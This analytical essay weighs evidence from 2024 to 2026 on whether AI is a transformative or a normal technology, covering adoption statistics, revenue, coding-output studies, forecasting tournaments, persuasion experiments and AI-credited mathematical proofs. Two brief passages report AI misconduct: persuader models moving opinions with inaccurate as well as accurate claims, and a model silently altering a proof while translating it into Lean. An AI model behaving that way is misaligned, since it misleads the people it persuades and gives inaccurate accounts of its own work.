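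Between late 2024 and mid-2026, the share of employed adults who used AI weekly rose from 28.2% to 39.2%, and the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% to 6.3%. Dividing the second share by the first implies that the average user went from using AI in about 14.5% of their work hours to 16%. Roughly three quarters of the growth in hours therefore came from new users, and the rest from heavier use per person.

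The time saved per hour of use has not clearly risen either, although the models have improved a great deal. It was between 34% and 39% at the start, depending on which quarters one compares, and is 34% now. This is mildly surprising if better models bring proportionate benefits at work. Later adopters may have jobs less suited to AI, which would lower the average.

Another explanation is that the questionnaire caps its answers. Users report how many more hours they would have needed last week without AI, and the highest option is "more than 4", so someone who would have needed 30 more hours gives the same answer as someone who would have needed five. The survey is therefore least able to measure the large savings that the transformative-AI forecast predicts. Adding higher brackets would fix this.

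Total savings rose by about half a percentage point a year, too little to stand out in the productivity statistics. In the latest quarter, savings hardly changed.

### What customers pay

Revenue avoids the problems of survey wording because it measures what people and firms spend on AI. According to Epoch AI, the annualised revenue of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. It has grown much more since then. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A source told Reuters in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

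Both figures are unaudited. Each is revenue from a short recent period scaled up to a full year, so it overstates annual sales if customers later leave. The two companies may also calculate their figures differently.

Together they come to about $135 billion a year. American employers pay more than $15 trillion a year in wages and benefits, so even if all of that revenue came from them, it would be less than 1% of what they spend on labor. The real share for these two companies is smaller because they also sell to consumers and customers abroad, but the total leaves out Google, Microsoft and other suppliers.

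Revenue is growing faster than the number of users, so the average customer is paying more. Surveys that count a firm as an adopter after a single use would miss this increase. But the increase could come from a few software companies with very large bills, and Allen notes that programming alone might justify much of the investment in AI. In that case, revenue could grow this way even while AI spreads slowly everywhere else.

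### Extending the Census series to 2029

Between November 2025 and July 2026, the share of firms using AI rose by 4 percentage points, or half a point a month. If the share keeps rising at that rate for the 41 months to the end of 2029, it will reach 42.5%.

Adoption of new technologies more often follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, faster in the middle and more slowly near the end. In the standard version, the odds of adoption (adopters divided by non-adopters) grow at a constant rate. The odds rose from 18/82 to 22/78, or by 28%, in eight months. If they keep growing at that rate, about half of firms will use AI by the end of 2029.

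Both projections are imprecise because the rates of 18% and 22% are rounded. The true rise could be anywhere from 3 to 5 points, which gives a range of 37% to 48% for the straight line and 42% to 59% for the S-curve. The S-curve also assumes that every firm eventually adopts AI. If adoption levelled off at 60%, the S-curve would reach only 44% by the end of 2029.

Growth could also slow for a time, as it did in mid-2025, when Gizmodo reported that adoption was falling slightly among firms with more than 250 employees. Firms' plans have become a better guide to adoption over the next six months. A Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, described by TechInformed, compared the share of firms that expected to use AI within six months with the share that did. In late 2023 adoption grew about half as fast as firms had expected. In late 2025 just over 20% expected to use AI, and six months later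 just over 21% did.

Adoption rates of 42% or 50% are compatible with both forecasts. If half of all firms used AI in at least one business function, that would fit the spread of a cheap and useful office tool. It would also fit *AI 2027*, whose forecast depends on what happens inside a few AI companies. Even 80% would be weak evidence for either forecast, because a firm that drafts one advertisement with AI every two weeks counts the same as one that uses AI to run its whole business.

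The share of work hours spent using AI is a more useful measure. If it keeps rising at the rate seen since late 2024, it will reach about 11% by the end of 2029 with linear growth, or about 15% with exponential growth. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 10% by 2030 overall and 24% in the rapid scenario. A share above 20% by then would therefore be evidence that AI had become far more capable.

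### Depth measures that would separate the forecasts

Hours of use are a seriously limited measure of adoption because they count only the time people spend working with AI. If AI took over a whole job, people would spend no time on it, so measured hours could fall even as the transformative-AI forecast came true.

A better measure would be how much work AI completes without human review. Review limits how much AI can speed up work. If a person needs a tenth of the old time to check each result, the work can go at most ten times faster. Anthropic's automation figures don't measure review, because a user can delegate a whole task and still read every line of the result. Researchers could take a random sample of finished work, such as insurance claims, invoices and software changes, and record how much of it no person had checked. If most of it went unchecked across many industries by 2029,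 and error rates had not risen, that would be strong evidence against the normal-technology forecast.

AI spending as a share of wages is easier to track, and it would rise if firms bought AI in place of labour. If OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled every year, it would exceed 10% of the American wage bill in a little over two years. Spending on that scale would be hard to explain as ordinary office software if most of the money came from firms using AI for their own work rather than from investors funding experiments. A low share would be harder to interpret, because AI could do a great deal of work for little money if competition pushed its price down far enough.

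AI use in safety-critical and regulated work would test the normal-technology forecast most directly, because Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays there. But the usual statistics overstate this use. In a survey by the American Medical Association, most doctors said they used AI, but many meant tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Doctors who ask for a second opinion still make the decision themselves, so a better measure would count the diagnoses, prescriptions and other consequential decisions that AI makes alone, with the approval of regulators and insurers.

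## Experiments and workplace studies: do faster tasks become more output?

Workers who save time with AI do not necessarily produce more, because their extra work still has to pass through steps such as checking, approval and sale. Narayanan and Kapoor expect these steps to become bottlenecks, making gains in overall output smaller than gains on individual tasks. Researchers now have evidence on this prediction and on another by Narayanan and Kapoor, that AI will not clearly beat trained people at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion.

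### From written code to released software

Software is a good place to look for lost gains because programmers leave a record of every stage. They save their work in small batches called commits. When they finish a piece of work, they submit a pull request so that colleagues can review the change and merge it into the shared code. Some projects then publish a release, which is a numbered version for users.

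Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used AI, and compared the two developers' output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The tools included autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which edit files while the developer watches; and autonomous agents, which work alone and submit their own pull requests.

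| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | +30% |

Excluding autonomous agents, commits rose by 145% and releases by 30%, so about a fifth of the gain seems to have reached users. If the agents' commits are included, commits rose by 180% and the share falls to about a sixth. That share is slightly too low, because the 30% rise in releases leaves out any effect of the agents.

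Even a fifth is uncertain, because the two percentages describe different groups of people. Most developers had published no releases in the weeks before they adopted AI, and the analysis of releases excludes them. Counting releases also ignores how much each one contains, so a team that publishes monthly could triple its new features without adding a release.

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the output of one stage rises by a factor *A* and human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

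[*θ* · *A*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/ρ).

Here *θ* is the weight of the earlier stage's output, and ρ is negative when extra output is a poor substitute for human effort. The autocomplete data fit best with *θ* at 0.75 and ρ at −3. With these values, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%, and would raise releases, four stages after that, by about 9%.

Autocomplete increased releases by a measured 10%, which is about equal to this limit. Interactive agents increased them by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also have helped with later stages. Demirer and colleagues draw the same conclusion from the agents' effects on commits and pull requests, and expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more of the later work.

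A ρ of −3 implies tighter bottlenecks than the range of −1.2 to −0.14 that Erdil and Besiroglu considered for the whole economy. In their formula, automating nine tenths of tasks would then produce about a 22-fold gain instead of a hundredfold one. But this value describes one industry over 30 weeks, and people can usually find more ways around a bottleneck given more time.

The gain shrinks further after software is released. The number of new apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet each month's new apps collected no more ratings in total during their first three months than before, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps and Chrome extensions did not increase either.

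Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the new apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. People also have limited time for their phones, so the total could stay flat even if AI wrote excellent apps. Software that companies write for their own use would be a better test because it can raise output without competing for leisure time, but the study doesn't cover it.

### One company's attempt to double its output

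A company can also try to speed up the step that limits its output. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

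AI probably did not cause the whole increase. When He's team compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI put the gain at 14% and 18%, and neither estimate is clearly distinguishable from zero. The team thinks these methods understate an effect that grows over time. They are confident that AI raised output but unsure by how much.

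Most of the extra pull requests passed review. The share that colleagues merged fell from 91% to 85%, so 87% of the increase remained after review. Merged pull requests per active developer rose by a factor of about 1.95. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, did not become a larger share of the total.

They passed because the company changed how it reviewed code. Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to deal with. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also commented less often. By April 2026, no person was reviewing about a third of the company's pull requests, which makes the company an early case of AI doing work that people don't check.

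It is too early to say whether quality suffered. Steady revert rates rule out a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't capture security holes or code that will be hard to maintain. Pull requests that fix bugs grew by a factor of 2.6, compared with 1.8 for pull requests overall. Developers may have been using AI to clear old bugs or repairing new ones that AI had introduced, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The study also didn't measure whether customers got a better product, so the share of the gain that reached final output is unknown.

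This case supports both sides. Review did become a bottleneck, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the company removed much of that bottleneck within ten months by handing review to AI, while factories took far longer to reorganise around electricity. The company was also a nearly ideal setting for AI, with no limit on AI spending and many new projects. Most large organisations depend on old code, and in code from before 2022, AI raised output by only 12%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 44% in newer code.

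In a well-known 2025 randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers working on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI than without it. Old code may partly explain the slowdown. Short studies also miss the gains that come with practice. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

### What to measure again

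The studies differ on why the gains grow. At He's company, AI raised output to 1.51 times its old level after three months of use and 1.99 times after nine, which looks like learning. Demirer and colleagues credit better models. Among people who adopted the programming agent Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain levelled off in mid-2025, then rose sharply when Anthropic released a stronger model, Opus 4.5, in November. The first users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same, saw no such rise.

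He and colleagues also looked for jumps after new models came out, and added an invented release date in August 2025 as a check. The invented release appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones, so they cannot tell from their data whether better models or practice mattered more. The answer matters because a better model reaches every user at once, while practice and reorganisation have to happen separately in each firm. If most of the gain comes from practice, the normal-technology forecast is more plausible.

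A simple way to follow the bottleneck would be to repeat the GitHub study every year and calculate

share passed on = percentage gain in releases ÷ percentage gain in commits.

This share was 28% for autocomplete and 19% for interactive agents, although agents doubled the gain in releases. The difference between the shares is within the margin of error, but a lower share for agents makes sense. When AI gets better only at writing code, the same reviewers have more code to check, so a smaller part of the gain reaches releases. A falling share therefore doesn't mean that AI has stopped being useful, and researchers should report the gain in releases alongside it.

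The normal-technology forecast implies that the share will stay low as models improve, then rise over many years as one firm after another reorganises its testing, approval and sales. The transformative-AI forecast implies that AI will take over those steps too, so the share should approach 100% soon after the models become capable enough, even in firms that have changed little else. Suppose that by 2029 AI has multiplied commits by five. If it has multiplied releases by 1.8, a fifth of the gain still reaches releases, and if it has multiplied them by four, three quarters does.

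The timing of a rise in releases would separate the forecasts better than the level reached, because a firm with enough time could reach three quarters through ordinary reorganisation. If releases rose within a few months of a new model at firms that had kept their old procedures, reorganisation could not explain the rise. Researchers would also have to check that people used the additional software, since a company can easily publish more versions that nobody uses.

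### Forecasting geopolitical events

AI has improved quickly at forecasting. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters still beat AI, and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the platform's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that hundreds of entrants took part and that other AIs came second and fifth. It also reports that in July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI level with superforecasters on the institute's changing set of questions.

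Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has not failed yet. They wrote that AI would not "meaningfully outperform" trained humans, and matching them is consistent with that. Their prediction is also about geopolitical events and applies particularly to teams with simple tools, whereas the Cup covered a wide variety of events and did not test AI against such teams.

Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) describes recent tournament results as closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests. Its author works with Preseen, one of the companies that enter AI forecasters, so he had little reason to downplay the results. Luck also affects who wins a large tournament. It is a less likely explanation for three AIs finishing in the top five, though systems built on similar language models may make the same lucky guesses.

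Some AI forecasters also bet real money. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, made 6% in about three months on a $100,000 portfolio. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, but this is weak evidence because it was one of the best returns in the market's history, and people who lose their bets don't get written about.

Narayanan and Kapoor make this prediction because they think people are already close to the irreducible error, the part of a forecast's error that nobody could remove with the information available. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event truly has a 70% chance, the best possible forecast is 70%, which scores 0.21 on average. A forecast of 60% scores 0.22. If human teams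 are usually this close, even a perfect AI can't beat them by much.

A lead this small is hard to detect. If every question were like this one, the perfect forecaster would need about 340 independent questions for her lead to reach twice its standard error. A fair test would therefore need several hundred geopolitical questions, and both sides would have to agree beforehand on how large a lead counts as meaningful.

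They would also have to agree on the tools. Alexander doubts that people are near the limit of forecasting ability, because evolution gave them no special talent for it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, written before these results, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends on tools rather than biology, and that advances in AI will often improve human forecasters too. This is true, but a team that can consult its AI opponent can copy the opponent's forecasts and never fall far behind, so the prediction is testable only if "simple" tools exclude anything that makes forecasts itself.

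Geopolitics also raises questions that the tournaments don't cover. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* accepts that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. But governments often need answers to conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock-market crash, and experts at the Forecasting Research Institute still thought AI was worse than top superforecasters at those.

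### Persuading people

The evidence on persuasion is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations in total. In three, participants rated a political policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best performers won prizes of up to £1,000.

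| Persuader | Shift in opinion, compared with an unrelated chat |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI, average of the first two experiments | 13.9 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap in persuasiveness but did not close it. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

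The AI seems to have won by making more factual claims, about 37 per conversation at full speed and 12 when slowed. Across the groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is narrower, covering only persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Someone who changes their view of a policy hasn't thereby acted, and the new view may serve their interests.

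The fourth experiment comes closer. After talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Donating is an action that costs the donor money, but many donors are glad to have given. Losing up to £1 that they had only just earned is also much less harm than the word "self-interest" suggests.

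Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction therefore still holds as worded, but the reasoning behind it looks weaker. They used persuasion as one of two examples to support their view that there are few real-world tasks in which human limits matter enough for AI to far outperform people. In text conversations, typing speed was one of those limits, and the AI's persuasive effect was more than one and a half times that of world-class debaters.

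If the AI's advantage comes from sheer volume, it should shrink in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 294 words in a second. The effects on opinions had also mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision roughly four and a half months later.

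The experiments also did not test the part of the prediction about teams with simple tools. A searchable library of prepared arguments would let canvassers paste a 300-word answer in a few seconds and might remove much of the AI's advantage. Researchers could test the self-interest part safely with small sums, by having AI and well-equipped teams each try to persuade participants to take a £1 bonus instead of £2 when nobody else receives the difference. If AI clearly beat the teams, the prediction would fail.

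## AI's share of results in science and mathematics

The transformative-AI forecast centers on AI automating invention, so AI's share of research output can help test it. That share can mean at least five things, and some of them would rise under either forecast. The table begins with the least informative.

| Measure | What a rise would show | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with AI-written text | Scientists use AI to write | A polished abstract counts the same as an invented study |
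| Research tasks done by AI | AI speeds up part of the work | Tasks differ greatly in importance |
| Projects led by AI | AI decides what to do next | Someone has to judge who led |
| Accepted results first found by AI | AI produces new knowledge | Unreported failures; uncredited human work |
| What research delivers: approved drugs, new materials, patents in use | Invention has sped up | Delays of many years |

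Both forecasts expect scientists to write with chatbots, so an increase in AI-written text barely favors either forecast. Invented references are one sign of such text, because they are a typical error of language models. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that Maxim Topaz and colleagues audited nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. About one in 277 papers from early 2026 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. This tenfold rise suggests that AI-written text is spreading, but it can't be used to measure how much there is, because it misses AI-written papers whose authors checked the references.

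Papers per scientist is also a weak measure of AI's share of results. Scientists who use AI may publish more because it speeds up their writing, or because productive people adopt new tools first. A useful study would follow the same scientists before and after they adopt AI, as Demirer and colleagues did with programmers, and check whether their papers become narrower or worse.

The share of tasks done by AI depends on how one counts them. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and produced more than 250,000 pages, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*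 (2026). That is about 6,000 pages a day, more than any person can write, so AI did nearly all of the work by volume. But Alpöge chose the approach, which may have mattered more than most of the pages.

### From old papers to open problems

Mathematics has the best evidence on who found a result first, and AI's record there changed quickly. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found published solutions. The website had listed the problems as open because its owner didn't know of a solution.

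In February 2026, 11 mathematicians ran a fairer test called First Proof, which gave AI a week to solve ten research problems that the setters had already solved. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* described the outcome as a sign that AI was not about to replace mathematicians. OpenAI entered an internal model and noted in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

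By August, OpenAI claimed to have proofs of ten results on which it said nobody had made progress for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company says that its model generated the mathematical arguments and that people helped prepare the manuscripts and the computer-checked versions. It put the cost at under $2,000 per problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many problems it had spent $2,000 on and failed to solve.

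Some of these results also drew more on earlier work than they first seemed to. According to Scientific American, experts traced the key step of one proof by OpenAI's model Astra to ideas in two papers from 2016 and 2019. A mathematician who co-wrote the 2019 paper still called the result creative. Human mathematicians combine old ideas too, so drawing on earlier work doesn't disqualify a discovery, but a result needs a thorough literature search before anyone counts it as first found by AI.

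### Navier–Stokes and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether their solutions can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Until this year, mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* presented a proof that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down, in finite time.

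People at OpenAI chose which problems the AI worked on. After hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium problems, they set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that the effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000 and took 88 hours. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

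It is less clear how much the agents' result depended on human work. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked on closely related problems for nearly a year, using OpenAI's programming tool Codex. They had found a similar breakdown in the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* describes these equations as a stepping stone to Navier–Stokes. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its account of what it drew from the pair's work. The company says that its researchers and agents saw none of the work before publication, but it concedes that it may have improved its models partly with anonymised records of what the pair did in its products.

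On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI also said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, these papers are better evidence of independent discovery than the Navier–Stokes proof, although the problems are less famous. But the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, would treat this as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

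Errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign in one argument, and revised 14 others. These 17 are 2.4% of the release, which is a minimum because few people had read the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field, number theory. Only seven seemed relevant to him and one had a computer-checked proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

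Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had computer-checked proofs by late November. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to prove correct or fixable, but some to contain serious errors. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. If there were 5,000 failures, for example, the 372 families would mean a success rate of about 7%.

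Epoch AI's list of 68 open Erdős problems avoids this uncertainty because it is fixed. AI solved two of them (3%) in a run with a fixed budget, and reports from all attempts bring the total to five (7%). These rates are not directly comparable with OpenAI's because the problems differ in difficulty, but they suggest that AI still fails on most open problems. Hundreds of successes can therefore come from a low success rate and a very large number of attempts. AI would still be valuable at a low success rate if each attempt were cheap and a computer could reject the failures.

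### What a computer-checked proof establishes

Most of these claims rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. They confirmed that:

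- the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, as experts had already written it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics;
- the code runs without errors on many people's machines;
- the theorem at the end of the code is exactly that statement;
- several independent programs accept the proof.

This is very strong evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, and it didn't depend on trusting Anthropic, but it doesn't give mathematicians an explanation. *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that even Alpöge doesn't yet understand all of the argument, and that he conceded his summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense".

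A Lean proof also doesn't vouch for the written paper that accompanies it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show this with a simple polynomial:

*p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1, which is never negative when *x* ≥ −1.

Researchers asked an AI model to translate a false proof into Lean. The proof factored a polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², but the model used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without noting the change. Lean accepted the translation, although the written proof was wrong.

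They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. At one point the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another function, while the Lean code uses five and so proves a weaker result. The theorem is still correct, as far as they can tell, but the written argument needs ordinary peer review. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

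In October OpenAI also claimed to have proved half of another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The blog post *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026) dates the written proof to 9 September and the completion of the Lean version to 16 October. Five outside physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists don't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, and that OpenAI has not released it.

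### What "independently" would have to mean

The joint essay in Asterisk from *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* says that in early 2029 AI will probably still be unable to "independently discover new science", but it does not define the phrase. The table applies three possible conditions for meeting it to the mathematical cases.

| Case | Who chose the question | Who found the argument | Outside checks by late November 2026 |
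|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force (OpenAI) | People | AI agents, with a dispute over human influence | Lean proof exists; written proof differs from it |
| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Unclear | AI, nearly always from one prompt, by OpenAI's account | Lean proofs for about 42% of main results |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI) | People | AI, using methods from the 1980s | Five physicists accept the Lean version |
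| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | Alpöge | Both | Lean communities certify it |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force (Alpöge and Buckmaster) | People | People, with AI's help | None reported |

The strictest condition is that the AI chooses the question. Some of the questions in the 722 manuscripts were very specific or went against what experts believed. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of them and suspect that the model posed them. OpenAI did not answer Scientific American's question about this.

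That condition is probably too strict, since a student who solves a problem from a famous list has still made a discovery. A fairer definition would let people name the problem but not suggest a method. The AI would also need to have no access to unpublished human work on the problem, including through its training data. An outside group would then have to confirm that the result was correct and new, and achieve similar successes with the same model.

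By this definition, the Riemann proof was a collaboration, because Alpöge steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. The Navier–Stokes proof doesn't meet it either, at least until someone resolves the question about training data. If OpenAI's account is accurate, some of the 722 manuscripts probably meet the conditions on method, correctness and novelty. They would still need to be replicated, which releasing the model would make possible. If outsiders could repeat even a few dozen of the discoveries from single prompts, the essay's expectation would have failed for mathematics more than two years early.

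The word "science" is also unclear. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof and no experiments are needed. The best-known claim from experimental science is much weaker. In September 2026 Anthropic credited Claude with helping to discover a new enzyme system, but a research group in Copenhagen says it had already studied the system for four years. So far there is no good public evidence that AI has independently discovered anything that needed new experiments.

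Independent discovery by AI before 2029 would favour the transformative-AI forecast, but less than it might seem to, because both groups expected it not to happen. The *AI 2027* team would be less surprised, since they only barely agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before then. As an invented example, if independent discovery had a 45% chance under the transformative-AI forecast and a 15% chance under the normal-technology forecast, the likelihood ratio would be three. The ratio should be lower if only mathematics counted, because rapid progress in a field with automatic checking is easier to reconcile with slow progress elsewhere.

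### Whether more results mean more progress

Even if AI's discoveries are real, Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that many new results may not mean much progress, as they have argued about the growing number of machine-learning papers.

Mathematicians' reactions partly support them. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that several mathematicians believed the Navier–Stokes proof but had learned very little from its 166 pages. Buckmaster thinks deeper insight into the equations could improve models of turbulence and of lift in aircraft, but a proof that nobody understands doesn't yet provide that insight. The physicist Edward Witten called the Yang–Mills result a "very important milestone" but thought it unlikely to change how physicists work.

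The time people have to read results is also becoming a bottleneck, much as it did for code review at He's company. An expert who spent one working week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need about 14 years to read them all once. The model took about three hours per result on average. Lean can check the results but can't determine which ones matter or why.

A certified answer can be useful before anyone understands it. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* explains that many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis. A proof would establish all of them, which would be real progress without any reorganisation of mathematics. The practical effect may be small, though, because people can already act as if those theorems are true.

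Several measurements would show how far the normal-technology reply is correct. The simplest is to repeat a version of First Proof every year, with problems fixed in advance, a set budget and a full list of failures. This would show whether AI is getting better at research or companies are just making more attempts. Researchers should also follow a random sample of AI's certified results for a few years, alongside human results of similar standing, and record how often later work relies on them. Plain citation counts are not enough, because AI can write the citing papers too.

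Algorithms may provide the earliest test of whether AI's research results are useful in practice, because a better algorithm can be put to use without building a factory or running a clinical trial. In October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a certain problem. If companies adopted many AI-discovered algorithms within a year or two and these substantially reduced computing costs, that would be strong evidence that the discoveries have practical value. But the new algorithms might be faster only on problems far larger than anyone needs to solve.

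Drugs are a much slower test. If finding a candidate takes four years and clinical trials and approval take eight, the whole process would be only 1.5 times as fast even if AI reduced the first stage to nothing. A candidate that AI found today would reach patients in the mid-2030s, so results from the AI-discovered drugs now in late trials can only reflect the much weaker systems of several years ago.

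AI could raise the number of new drugs sooner by choosing better candidates. If one candidate in ten normally passes its trials and AI raised this to two in ten, approvals would double without shorter trials. With about 100 AI-discovered candidates and 100 others, a difference of that size would be twice its standard error. The two groups would need to cover similar diseases and targets, because a company that uses AI to improve on existing drugs will succeed more often than one that tries something new.

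A large change in the number of drug approvals would also be visible soon after it began. If regulators approved 50 new drugs in a typical year, chance would move the total by about seven either way. By the same formula used for productivity, a 10% increase would take about eight years to stand out, while a doubling would be obvious in the first year. Under the normal-technology forecast, AI's share of discoveries could rise for many years before the number of useful products does. If the transformative-AI forecast is right, that delay should shrink as AI takes over more of the steps between a discovery and its use.

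## AI's share of AI research

If the transformative-AI forecast is right, AI research should change before the rest of the economy does. Kokotajlo and his co-authors expect fully automated AI research to end the period that both camps call normal. Only a few companies would need to adopt it, so it could begin years before GDP or employment responds. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, some economic models predict that full automation would produce, within months, progress that would take many years at the current rate.

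AI companies have published several figures on the share of AI research that AI now does. How much AI speeds up that research matters more but is harder to find out.

### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

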